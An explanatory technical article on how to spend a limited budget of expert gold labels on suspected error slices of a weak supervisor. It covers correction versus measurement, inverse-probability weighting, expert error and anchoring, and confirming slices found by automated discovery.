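# Spending a limited budget of expert labels on suspected error regions of a weak supervisor

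## What is decided when a fixed budget of expert labels is spent on suspected error regions?

Weak supervision is a way of making training data when correct labels cost too much to collect in bulk. A cheap and fallible model or rule, the weak supervisor, labels the whole dataset, and a more capable model, the strong model, learns from those labels. Experts can supply gold labels, which for most purposes count as correct, but only for a small number of items, so somebody has to choose which ones. The obvious choice is items from regions where the weak supervisor seems to make many errors. Whether that is a good choice depends on what the gold labels are for, and the people who pay for them often want to use them for several purposes at once.

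Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) made training a strong model on a weaker one's labels a research topic of its own in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using it as a stand-in for humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Their strong models usually outperformed the weak supervisors. On language tasks, GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy GPT-4 reached with correct labels. Later methods sometimes do much better. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes AI agents that found a way to recover 97% of the gap on a chat dataset with two small open models, though one of their methods brought no significant gain on a production model. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) discarded the weak labels that a small network scored as unreliable and trained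 strong models on the rest. In six of eight comparisons on general-knowledge questions, these models did at least as well, within statistical error, as models trained on correct labels.

The decision is which items get an expert label, since the weak labels already exist and the budget for expert labels is fixed. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied the prior question of how to split money between many cheap labels and a few good ones. Expert checking can correct a doubtful weak label, whereas filtering only removes it.

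A slice is a set of items that share some feature, such as a topic or membership in a cluster of similar texts, and slices may overlap. Slice discovery is the automatic search for slices where a model errs more than average. It produces a list of flagged slices, which are suspected of high error but not yet confirmed by fresh gold labels. Strata divide the whole dataset so that every item belongs to exactly one stratum. The simplest pair of strata is a flagged slice and the rest of the dataset.

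### The running example

Suppose a weak supervisor has given a yes-or-no label to each of 100,000 items, and slice discovery has flagged 10,000 of them.

| | Items | Error rate | Wrong weak labels | Share of all wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged slice | 10,000 | 40% | 4,000 | 47% |
| Everything else | 90,000 | 5% | 4,500 | 53% |
| Whole dataset | 100,000 | 8.5% | 8,500 | 100% |

Experts can label 1,000 items, or one in a hundred. The people running the project know the size of each region and suspect where the errors are, but they don't know the values in the last three columns.

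A contrast this steep does occur in practice. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had experts re-examine 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. They found faults in 57% of the virology questions, and they estimate that 6.49% of the whole benchmark is faulty. (Only about a third of the virology questions had a plainly wrong answer key. Many of the other faults were unclear questions.)

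In the table, the slice has a tenth of the items and nearly half of the wrong labels, so it is an excellent place to look, but slightly more than half of the wrong labels lie outside it. A team with ten times the budget could correct the entire slice and still have 4,500 wrong labels left.

### Why errors with a pattern do more harm

Some wrong labels hurt the strong model more than others, because a model in training tends to average out errors that follow no pattern and to learn the ones that do. Slices therefore matter for more than making many wrong labels easy to find.

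Burns and colleagues tested this directly in an appendix. They took a language model's internal representation of SciQ, a set of science questions, and trained weak supervisors that could use only some of its features. The supervisors then labeled about 13,000 questions, and a student trained on those labels. The student had access to all the features, so it could reproduce its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included. It barely improved on the supervisor, and it agreed with the weak labels far more often than those labels were right. When the team instead used labels that were equally accurate but had errors from random flips, the student became much more accurate than its training labels. In a further test, they flipped the labels of the longest prompts, in effect a slice defined by length, and the student learned those errors much faster than it learned the errors of a real weak model.

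There is a formula for the simplest case. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, consider a student that fits a linear model to a teacher's outputs by least squares, with inputs that follow a Gaussian distribution. The student's expected squared error, beyond the noise in the outcomes themselves, is

$$\delta^\top \Sigma\, \delta \;+\; \frac{\tau^2 d}{n-d-1}.$$

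Here $n$ is the number of labeled items, $d$ the number of input features and $\Sigma$ their covariance. The vector $\delta$ is the teacher's systematic error, the amount by which its coefficients are off, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of its scattered error. If $d = 100$ and $\tau^2 = 1$, the scattered term is 0.1 with 1,101 labels and 0.001 with 100,101 labels. The systematic term does not contain $n$, so adding more weak labels does not shrink it. Checking how well the student agrees with its teacher does not reveal it.

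That formula does not cover yes-or-no labels or large neural networks, but evidence from messier settings supports the same conclusion. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that methods for picking out clean examples can do considerably worse when errors depend on the item than when they are spread evenly across items, because true and false labels become harder to tell apart. The harm also depends on the student, which inherits only the errors it can represent, as Li and Cai (2026) prove for linear learners in *Accuracy Is Not Value*.

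The errors in a slice with a 40% error rate may be random or systematic. If the 4,000 wrong labels fell at random within the slice, right labels would still outnumber wrong ones 60 to 40 among similar items, and a strong model with enough data could recover the right answer. If they all fell on one recognizable kind of item, such as sentences with a double negative, the labels there would be wrong every time and the strong model would learn the errors. The counts in the running example are the same in both cases, but the strong model would not benefit equally from correction.

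### What one gold label can do

An expert's verdict on a single item can serve three purposes, and they reward extra labels very differently.

Expert labels can help confirm or clear a flagged slice. This takes few labels when the contrast is as large as in the example. Fifty items drawn at random from the slice would contain about 20 wrong weak labels if the error rate is 40%, and two or three if the slice is no worse than everything else. Fifty labels more or less settle whether the suspicion is right, and the next fifty add little.

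A gold label can correct a wrong weak label. The usual measure is the correction yield, the number of wrong weak labels found per gold label bought. For random draws within the slice, the yield is constant at 0.40, so the thousandth label is as likely to find an error as the first. The other 60% of the gold labels agree with the weak label and leave the dataset unchanged.

Gold labels can also help estimate how accurate the weak labels are, and a gold label that agrees with the weak label then counts as much as one that disagrees. Halving the uncertainty of the estimate takes about four times as many labels, so returns diminish, though more slowly than for confirmation.

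Published projects tend to pursue only one purpose. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, chose correction. Their method sends experts the items on which an AI labeler is least certain until, with high probability, the share of wrong labels in the finished dataset is below a chosen limit. They state that their aim is an accurately labeled dataset, not statistical inference. Gema and colleagues chose measurement and did not add their experts' suggested answers to the benchmark.

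OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was closer to confirming a suspicion. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that engineers reviewed the 138 problems that one of the company's models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found material faults in 59.4% of them. That rate describes only the problems that already looked suspicious. For the full set, the audit establishes that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4%, are faulty, but the engineers did not review the other 362.

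### Three numbers that go by the name of accuracy

Part of the trouble with "measuring accuracy" is that the phrase covers three different quantities, and an expert's corrections change only one of them.

The weak supervisor's accuracy on this dataset is the share of its original labels that are right, 91.5% in the example. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, define the matching error as the finite-pool risk,

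$$R_D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big),$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the model's answer on item $i$, $y_i$ is the correct answer, and for yes-or-no labels the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The number is unknown but fixed. Nothing the experts do afterwards alters it, because it concerns the labels as the supervisor first gave them.

Candès and colleagues set out to control the accuracy of the corrected dataset. If experts check 1,000 random items from the slice and correct the 400 or so wrong labels they find, accuracy rises from 91.5% to 91.9%. That gain can be calculated by counting the corrections, but the accuracy itself has to be estimated. The corrected dataset matches the gold labels on every checked item by construction, so comparing the two gives no information about the 99,000 unchecked items.

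The weak supervisor's accuracy on new inputs is what matters to anyone who plans to keep using it. Liu and colleagues call the error on such inputs the population risk, which is the average loss over everything the input source might produce. *Active Testing* (2021), which introduced the evaluation method of that name, treats the error on a fixed test set as an unbiased estimate of this risk. The estimate is unbiased when the test items come from the same source as the new inputs. In the example, accuracy on the test set and on new inputs would then be nearly equal, because chance variation in a sample of 100,000 is only about 0.09 percentage points. But if three in ten new inputs resembled the flagged slice, instead of one in ten, accuracy on new inputs would be 84.5%, even though the supervisor had not changed. Mallen and Belrose mildly caution that the accuracy of the weak labels in their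 own experiments is an imperfect guide to accuracy on the target task, because the training and test items differ slightly.

A team that corrects 400 labels and then reports that "the supervisor is 91.9% accurate" has confused the first two quantities. If it then deploys the supervisor on that basis, it has confused all three.

### Corrections against measurement

Suppose the team estimates the first quantity, the weak supervisor's error rate on this dataset, as the share of checked items where the weak label was wrong. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how the team chose which items to check.

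If the choice were repeated many times by the same rule, each repetition would give an estimate. Bias is the difference between the average of those estimates and the true 8.5%. Variance is the average squared difference between each estimate and that average. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it is in percentage points.

An audit sample of 1,000 items drawn at random from the whole dataset gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate. The estimate's variance is close to $p(1-p)/n = 0.085 \times 0.915 / 1000$, which gives a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. Roughly 95% of such samples would give an estimate between 6.8% and 10.2%.

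If the 1,000 items are drawn from the flagged slice instead, the standard error is only about 1.5 points, but the estimates center on 40%, so the bias is 31.5 points. More labels make this worse in a sense, because they shrink the standard error without reducing the bias. If the experts labeled all 10,000 items in the slice, the estimate would be exactly 40% every time.

The table gives the expected result of four ways to spend the budget, with random draws inside each group.

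| Where the 1,000 gold labels go | Wrong labels corrected | Wrong labels left | Errors among checked items | Bias against the true 8.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in the flagged slice | 400 | 8,100 | 40% | +31.5 points |
| Half in the slice, half elsewhere | 225 | 8,275 | 22.5% | +14 points |
| At random over the whole dataset | 85 | 8,415 | 8.5% | none |
| All outside the slice | 50 | 8,450 | 5% | −3.5 points |

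For correcting errors, gold labels are best used in the slice, where each one finds an average of 0.40 wrong labels, eight times the 0.05 it would find elsewhere. The total gain is still small. Even if the experts checked only wrong labels, they could fix just 1,000 of the 8,500 and raise the dataset's accuracy by one percentage point. The case for correcting a slice therefore depends less on the gain in accuracy than on the chance that its errors are the kind a strong model would learn.

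Measuring the overall error rate, by contrast, favors labeling outside the slice, since nine-tenths of the dataset lies there. Weighting each gold label by the share of the dataset it represents can remove the bias in the second row of the table, but not in the first, where every label is in the slice. Those labels are compatible with an overall error rate anywhere from about 4%, if everything outside the slice is right, to about 94%, if everything outside it is wrong.

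## Why does labeling suspected slices distort measured accuracy, and what removes the distortion?

Suppose the team uses 800 of its 1,000 gold labels on the flagged slice and 200 on everything else. The experts will find about 320 wrong weak labels in the slice and 10 outside it. The plain average error rate is then 330 in 1,000, or 33%, when the true rate is 8.5%. Even if all the experts' verdicts are correct, the average is too high because the slice supplies 80% of the checked items but only 10% of the dataset.

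Published scores can shift for the same reason. Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026), in *WhoSaidIt*, built a dataset of short texts with labels for what each text reveals about its speaker, such as age or diet. They could relabel only part of the dataset, so they oversampled texts where a language model disagreed with the existing label. On this subset, the best of four models reached an F1 score of 0.44 at spotting child speakers. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.) On the larger test set that the subset came from, F1 exceeded 0.7. Both figures are imperfect, because most of the larger set still carried its old labels, and Gao and colleagues warn against treating the subset as an unbiased sample.

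### Weighting the labels

One remedy is to estimate the error rate in each stratum separately and then combine the results according to size:

$$\hat p_{\text{strat}} = \sum_h W_h\, \hat p_h .$$

Here $W_h$ is the share of the dataset in stratum $h$, and $\hat p_h$ is the share of checked items in that stratum whose weak label was wrong. In the example, the expected estimate is $0.1 \times 0.40 + 0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.085$. If items are drawn at random within each stratum, $\hat p_h$ is correct on average, and so is the weighted estimate. This holds however the team splits the budget, as long as each stratum gets some labels.

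The Horvitz–Thompson estimate does the same job item by item. Let $\pi_i$ be the sampling probability of item $i$, and let $e_i$ be 1 if its weak label is wrong and 0 otherwise. For a sample $S$ from $N$ items,

$$\hat p_{\text{HT}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S} \frac{e_i}{\pi_i}.$$

An item in the slice has an 800 in 10,000 chance of being checked, so each checked item there stands for 12.5 items. Outside the slice the chance is 200 in 90,000, so each checked item stands for 450. The 320 errors found in the slice therefore count as 4,000, and the 10 found outside it count as 4,500. The total is 8,500 errors in 100,000 items, an error rate of 8.5%.

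The estimate is unbiased for any set of nonzero sampling probabilities. Item $i$ adds $e_i/\pi_i$ to the sum with probability $\pi_i$ and adds nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is $e_i$. This holds wherever the errors are, so if slice discovery flags the wrong region, the team wastes labels but the estimate stays unbiased.

For separate strata with fixed sample sizes, the two formulas give the same number, but overlapping slices require the item-by-item version. If a team samples two overlapping slices independently at 8% each, an item in both has a chance of $1 - 0.92^2$, about 15.4%, of being sampled, so it should count for 6.5 items. The usual weight of 12.5 would count it almost twice.

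The method also works when the sampling probability varies from item to item. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run daily at Pinterest for over a year, estimating the share of views that goes to content that breaks a given policy. The system uses a risk score to make suspicious content more likely to enter the sample, then weights each item by the inverse of its sampling probability. If the risk score becomes less accurate, the confidence interval tends to widen, but the estimate remains unbiased.

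Weighting makes the estimate less precise. In the running example, one extra error among the 200 items outside the slice moves the estimate by 0.45 percentage points, while one extra error in the slice moves it by about 0.01. The weighted estimate has a standard error of 1.4 points, compared with 0.9 for an audit sample of the same size.

Weighting can also reverse a conclusion. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, used an automated judge to decide whether a later paper matched an AI-generated research forecast. The judge accepted about 1.7% of 51,770 forecast-paper pairs. An expert then checked 40 accepted and 40 rejected pairs, and saw a match in 36 of the accepted pairs and 6 of the rejected ones. By a plain count, the judge found 36 of the 42 matches, or 86%. But rejected pairs made up over 98% of the pool, and weighting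 the counts by the size of each group lowers the estimate to between 7% and 12%. A larger follow-up with Horvitz–Thompson weights and different annotators estimated it at 4.3%.

### Every item needs a known, nonzero chance

An item with no chance of selection contributes nothing to the estimate, whether its weak label is right or wrong. So weighting cannot help when all 1,000 labels go to the slice, and only an assumption about the other 90,000 items could narrow the range of 4% to 94%.

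Always taking the top-ranked items causes the same problem, but it is harder to notice. Suppose the team ranks all 100,000 items by how suspicious they look and sends the top 1,000 to the experts. Those items have a sampling probability of 1, and the other 99,000 have a probability of 0. Even if the sample includes items from every topic, no set of weights can make it represent the rest, because none of them could have been selected.

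Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested ways of using human labels to correct statistical analyses of machine-labeled text. One method, design-based supervised learning, tolerates any pattern of error in the machine labels, provided the sampling probabilities are known and never fall below some positive minimum. They compared uniform random sampling with taking the items on which the model was least confident, and with drawing items in proportion to their predicted error while mixing in 10% uniform draws. Taking only the least confident items violates the requirement on sampling probabilities, yet they found only minor differences between the sampling methods.

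The condition can matter in practice despite that result. Baumann and colleagues scored whether an analysis reached the right conclusion about a difference between two groups. A bias that affects both groups equally can cancel out of that comparison, but it would remain in an overall error rate.

A team can still check all of its most suspicious items, because an item's selection probability can be 1. It could check the top 800 with certainty and draw the other 200 at random from the remaining 99,200. Each of the top items would then count once and each random item 496 times. Pinterest's system instead adds a small constant to every item's sampling weight, and it gives items without a risk score a typical score. The minimum chance of selection must not be too small, because with 100,000 items, a single error on an item that had a one-in-100,000 chance would add 100 percentage points to the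 estimated error rate.

The choice of which unsuspicious items to check also matters. For studies in which a language model's label decides which units count as treated, *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) recommends auditing both flagged and unflagged units, with the unflagged checks aimed at places where missed cases are likely. In its example, 13% of postings are treated and the model misses 55% of those. A random sample of 250 postings would contain only about 18 misses, and the precision of the corrected result would depend on those few.

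The selection probabilities must be known as well as nonzero. If experts skip items they find hard, those items have a lower chance of getting a verdict than the plan assumed, and nobody knows how much lower. The estimate can also be biased if early gold labels determine later sample sizes, or if the team defines slices based on errors in the same labels it then uses to score them. Active testing needs its own weighting formula, LURE, when each choice of item depends on earlier verdicts.

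*MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Zhang, August 2026), a revision of a benchmark of 1,082 questions about long documents, shows how an efficient search for errors can leave the error rate unknown. The audit concentrated on questions that one system had answered confidently but scored zero on, because in such cases the system is sometimes right and the answer key wrong. It led to changes in 106 annotations (9.8%). In 26 cases the recorded answer was plainly wrong, and in 38 the revision altered the question.

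Zhang does not quote 9.8% as the benchmark's error rate, and says that the corpus-wide rate "remains unmeasured" without a uniform random audit. On about 95 counting and listing questions, a capable system disagreed with the key, but the audit could not prove the key wrong. Zhang did check all 208 questions marked "Not answerable" for one narrow fault, whether "none" or "0" should also count as correct, and widened the key for 14 of them. A random audit of 100 questions would have been enough to estimate an overall rate near 10% to within about six percentage points.

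The choice of questions to audit can affect model scores too. Auditing only the questions on which one system scored zero can raise that system's score but cannot lower it, because nobody reviews the faulty answer keys that the system matched.

### Mistakes by the experts

Weighting corrects for which items the experts checked, but it does nothing about wrong verdicts. Suppose experts mislabel 3% of items, regardless of the weak label. Outside the slice, where the true error rate is 5%, they catch 97% of the wrong weak labels and raise a false alarm on 3% of the right ones. The measured rate is

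$$0.05 \times 0.97 + 0.95 \times 0.03 = 0.077,$$

or 7.7%. In the slice, the same 3% of mistakes turns a true rate of 40% into 40.6%. False alarms can only come from correct weak labels, so they do most damage where nearly all the weak labels are correct. In the slice, missed errors almost cancel them out. Outside it there are few errors to miss, and that region makes up 90% of the dataset. The weighted estimate for the whole dataset rises from 8.5% to 11.0%. Buying more gold labels would only make the team more confident in the wrong number.

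These mistakes also make correcting labels less useful. In the 200 checks outside the slice, the experts would fix about 10 wrong labels and make about 6 right ones wrong. In the 800 checks inside it, they would fix about 310 wrong labels and make 14 right ones wrong.

Dobi and colleagues give the general relation for a fallible labeler. In their system the labeler is a language model, but the arithmetic is the same for a human expert:

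$$p_{\text{measured}} = r\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

Here $p$ is the true rate, $r$ is the share of real errors the labeler catches, and $f$ is the share of correct items on which it raises a false alarm. False alarms dominate when the true rate is low. If only 0.1% of views are violations, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% is enough to make about half of all detections false.

Solving for $p$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, $p = (p_{\text{measured}} - f)/(r - f)$. In the running example, it turns the measured 11.0% back into 8.5%, but the result depends heavily on the assumed expert error rate. Assuming a 2% error rate instead of 3% would give 9.4%, and assuming 4% would give 7.6%. Dobi and colleagues estimate $r$ and $f$ on a subsample from the same sampling design, because a labeler may do worse on risky items than on ordinary ones, and a test set chosen for convenience would not reflect the mix of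 the two.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses a similar correction for human labels that evaluate an automated judge, but it needs the further assumption that, given the true answer, the human's mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. This is doubtful for hard items. If a double negative misleads both the weak supervisor and the expert, their shared wrong answer counts as correct, and the measured error rate comes out too low.

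Some items may have no settled answer. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had a radiologist and two trainees regrade 50 knee X-rays that a public repository had graded as either clearly healthy or clearly arthritic. The three readers graded the images independently, without seeing the repository's grades, and then met to resolve their disagreements. They placed 23 of the 50 images in an uncertain grade between healthy and arthritic.

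Changing the reference labels altered the study's main finding. Help from an AI classifier raised high-school students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when measured against the repository's labels, a statistically significant gain. Against the panel's labels, their accuracy on the 27 clear images rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could have been chance. The panel's labels are not obviously more reliable, since its members' initial agreement was modest. Baltay and colleagues therefore also reran their analysis with every uncertain image counted as healthy and then with every one counted as arthritic. A team checking weak labels could likewise let experts answer "unclear" and report the error rate with those items counted each way. Dropping the unclear items would be the same mistake as never sampling them, because they could not count toward the error rate.

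### What the experts see before they judge

Experts often review an existing label, which can influence their answer. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 crowdworkers, some of whom saw suggestions from a language model, marked the themes in quotations from community conversations. The same GPT-4 labels had an average F1 of 0.47 when scored against workers who had seen no suggestions, and 0.79 when scored against workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as text. The task was subjective and the workers were not specialists, so this is probably near the upper end of the effect.

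But specialists can also be swayed by AI suggestions. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the share of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI estimate in view. In about 7% of the assisted assessments, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer when shown a wrong AI estimate. Some of those reversals might have happened anyway, because people's estimates vary from one session to the next. But in a statistical model of the final answers, the AI's estimate had nearly as much weight as the expert's own earlier one. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, and time pressure increased reliance.

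The AI estimates also improved the experts' performance overall. Showing experts the weak label may therefore be reasonable when the only aim is to correct the dataset. It is a poor idea when the aim is to measure the weak supervisor, because it pulls the gold labels toward the labels being tested. If seeing the weak label led experts to accept a quarter of the wrong ones, the weighted estimate in the running example would fall from 8.5% to 6.4%, and the number of corrections would fall from 330 to about 250.

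Asking for an independent judgment first helps only if that judgment is the one used to measure accuracy. In the first study by Li and colleagues, the expert labeled the pairs without seeing the automated judge's output, then reconsidered the disagreements after reading its verdict and reasons. In the end, the expert agreed with 36 of the judge's 40 matches, or 90%. Eight annotators who worked without seeing the judge's output agreed with only 45.6% of its matches. Li and colleagues caution that the annotators had only brief instructions and agreed poorly with one another, so influence from the judge may not explain the whole gap.

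Reconsidering only the disagreements is also flawed because it can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. Gao and colleagues also showed model outputs only after the annotators' first judgment, and a senior expert then reviewed selected disagreements. They kept the annotator's original label when the evidence for a change was unclear. A team could catch false alarms without biasing the count by sending a second expert an unmarked mix of disputed and undisputed items.

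*RedactionBench* (2026) offers a simple test of whether reviewers are independent. It defines an expert redactor as someone whose final answer does not depend on the starting point, and it gave annotators texts with varying amounts of the correct redaction already in place. Those given more of it scored higher. The correlation was weak, at 0.16 over 831 passages, but clear enough that the benchmark estimates human performance only from passages that started with none of the redaction in place.

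These studies manipulated or compared what people saw of an answer. Knowing that an item comes from a suspected region could plausibly bias an expert in the opposite direction, toward finding fault. To guard against both biases, the team can shuffle items from the slice with items from elsewhere, hide the flag and the weak label, and ask for the correct label instead of a verdict on the existing one. A computer can then compare the expert's label with the weak label. *Who Is the Regression About?* takes a similar precaution by requiring auditors to work without knowing the outcome under study.

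### Reusing the labels after correction

Correcting labels doesn't change the original supervisor's error rate, so the same gold labels can still measure it as long as the team keeps a copy of the original weak labels. Replacing the 330 wrong labels lowers the dataset's error rate by 0.33 points, to about 8.2%.

A team may also train a corrector, a model that learns from the gold labels how to fix weak labels that nobody checked. The team cannot judge how well the corrector works from those same 1,000 gold labels alone. A corrector that memorized the checked items and left every other weak label unchanged would match all 1,000 gold labels, but the dataset would still contain 8,170 errors.

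Testing the corrector fairly requires gold labels that weren't used to train it. The team could set aside 200 of its 1,000 labels at random, or train several correctors and hold back a different portion each time. The held-out labels would still need their weights, because about 160 of the 200 would come from the flagged slice, and a plain average would mostly measure the corrector's accuracy on that tenth of the dataset.

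## How far can a flagged slice be trusted before experts check it?

In the running example, the flagged slice has an error rate of 40%, but nobody on the project knows that when the method first flags it. As far as they know, the slice might be no worse than the rest of the dataset. The probability of this depends mostly on how many groups of items the method searched and how many known errors it had available.

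### How slice discovery finds candidates

Most methods turn each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar items close together. They then look for neighborhoods with many errors and rank or describe them.

An early example is Domino, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *DOMINO*. It embeds images with a model trained on pictures and text together, then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of overlapping clusters. An ordinary mixture model groups items by similarity alone. Domino's also takes account of errors, by maximizing

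$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i \mid S_j)\,\big[P(y_i \mid S_j)\,P(\hat y_i \mid S_j)\big]^{\gamma}.$$

Here $S_j$ is membership in cluster $j$, $z_i$ is the item's embedding, $y_i$ is its correct label and $\hat y_i$ is the model's prediction. If $\gamma$ is zero, the clustering ignores the model's errors. If $\gamma$ is large, the method groups items that the model got wrong in the same way, even when they have little else in common. Domino then looks for a phrase that describes each cluster. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings where they already knew of a slice on which the model did badly. Domino identified that slice in 36% of the settings, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods.

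Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, search for a bad slice directly. They link each item to its nearest neighbors and give it a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, choosing the weights to maximize

$$\sum_i w_i \ell_i + \lambda \sum_{i,j} w_i w_j q_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i w_i \le \alpha n.$$

The first sum rewards items with a high loss $\ell_i$. The second rewards choosing neighbors together, since $q_{ij}$ is 1 when $j$ is among the nearest neighbors of $i$ and 0 otherwise. The slice consists of the top fraction $\alpha$ of the $n$ items. On benchmark slices with noisy training labels, 61% of the method's top ten items belonged to the known slice, compared with 52% for Domino. But the method returns a slice of the requested size whether or not a bad slice exists.

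*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) groups the errors of models that first predict readable concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" in a photo of a skin lesion, and then predict a label from those concepts. It takes only the items the model got wrong, finds the concepts that most affect the model's predictions, and clusters the errors by the model's scores on those concepts. A cluster ranks high if its items share the same wrong prediction, lie close together and are reasonably numerous.

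That ranking cannot reflect the error rate, because the clusters contain only errors. A topic with 20,000 items and a 5% error rate would supply 1,000 similar errors, so it could top the list even though its labels are more accurate than the dataset's average.

### Where the known errors come from

All three methods start from a validation set with correct labels, which a team using weak supervision lacks. If the team used 200 of its 1,000 gold labels on a random seed set, it would find about 17 errors. With 100 clusters of equal size, there would be an average of two gold labels per cluster, and most clusters would have no known errors. According to the 2025 paper on *GH-ESD*, a method for finding error slices in vision tasks, statistics alone may miss kinds of failure that are rare in the evaluation data.

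Domino raises another difficulty because it uses gold labels to decide which items belong to a slice. The other 99,800 items have none, so the team would have to assign them by their embeddings alone.

When few errors are known, teams can use substitutes such as the weak supervisor's low confidence or disagreement between several models. These signals are easy to compute for every item, but they miss errors that the models share and make with high confidence.

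Model confidence failed to expose many label errors in RVL-CDIP, a set of 400,000 labeled document images. Automated detectors train a model on the labels and then look for labels to which the model gives low probability. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) explains that the errors are frequent and result from category boundaries that nobody specified. A model trained on the labels therefore learns the wrong convention and assigns high confidence to wrong labels. Burns and colleagues found that strong models also readily learn errors with a pattern, so searching for low-confidence labels may miss the slices that matter most.

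Disagreement between models also misses errors that the models share. When models disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, but their agreement is weak evidence that a label is right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that one pair of related Llama models chose the same wrong answer on 97% of the multiple-choice questions they both got wrong, compared with a third if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models also tended to have more correlated errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question on its benchmark chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

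### The worst of a hundred harmless clusters

Suppose the dataset falls into 100 clusters, and every one has the same true error rate of 8.5%. Experts label 20 random items in each. A typical cluster shows one or two errors, but the chance that a given cluster shows five or more is

$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{20}{k}\,0.085^{k}\,0.915^{20-k} \approx 0.023.$$

About two of the 100 clusters will therefore appear to have an error rate of 25% or more. On average, the worst-looking cluster will show 5.4 errors in 20, or 27%, more than three times its true rate.

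This search would also need 2,000 gold labels, twice the team's budget. With ten labels per cluster, about five harmless clusters would show an error rate of at least 30%.

In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) examine the problem of using the same results to pick out a pattern and to measure its strength. They tested 34 candidate patterns in a language model's errors on LongBench v2, a benchmark of questions about long texts. In the most striking case, one group's error rate was 36 percentage points lower than that of the other examples, but the gap was only 5 points on held-out examples.

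Selection can exaggerate real patterns too. Repantis and colleagues built a test in which some questions needed three table lookups instead of one. The error rate on the three-lookup questions was 67 percentage points higher than on the one-lookup questions in the data used for the search, and 48 points higher in the held-out half.

### Confirming a slice with fresh labels

To check whether a flagged slice is really bad, the team has to draw new items from it at random and judge it by those alone. Another 20 labels from one of the unlucky clusters would contain 1.7 errors on average. Pooling them with the original 20, which contained five errors, would give 6.7 errors in 40, or 17%, which is still about twice the true rate.

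The table shows how well different tests separate a slice with a 25% error rate from one at the dataset's average of 8.5%.

| Fresh gold labels | Errors needed to confirm | Chance that an 8.5% slice passes | Chance that a 25% slice passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 2.3% | 59% |
| 30 | 6 | 3.8% | 80% |
| 40 | 7 | 5.0% | 90% |
| 60 | 12 | 0.4% | 85% |

Forty labels are enough for a single slice, but detecting a difference as small as 15% versus 8.5% with about the same reliability would take around 200.

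A slice that fails the test may still contain a real error pattern. Repantis and colleagues simulated audits of 115 to 160 examples, with one real pattern in each audit. When the pattern raised the error rate by 15 percentage points, their procedure confirmed it less than 10% of the time.

Testing several slices makes a false alarm more likely. If the team tested ten harmless slices with the 40-label rule, there would be a 40% chance that at least one passed. The 60-label rule would cut that to about 4%, but it would use 600 of the 1,000 gold labels.

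### Controlling false discoveries

Requiring near-certainty about every slice takes many labels, so the usual alternative is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of confirmed slices that are not really bad. According to *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023), a limit of 10% means that about 90% of the flagged groups should truly exceed the chosen threshold. The paper uses this looser standard because a false flag does less harm than a false assurance that a model performs well. The same reasoning applies to label budgets, where a false flag mainly wastes gold labels.

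Slice Finder, which Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) describe in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, was an early tool with this kind of control. It searches for slices defined by recorded features, such as people with a doctorate, and reports a slice only if its difference from the rest of the data is both large and statistically significant.

Slice Finder controls false discoveries with a procedure called alpha-investing, which aims to keep the expected number of false discoveries, divided by the expected number of all discoveries, below a chosen limit. The search starts with a small allowance of false-alarm risk. Each test uses some of this allowance and each significant result restores some, so the number of tests doesn't have to be fixed in advance. Slice Finder tests simple, large slices first because most true discoveries are expected there.

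Slice Finder shortlists slices with a large observed difference and then tests them on the same data. This weakens the test, because some slices made the shortlist partly by chance. *SubROC* (2025) avoids the problem by searching one part of the data and testing on another, and it corrects for the number of slices tested.

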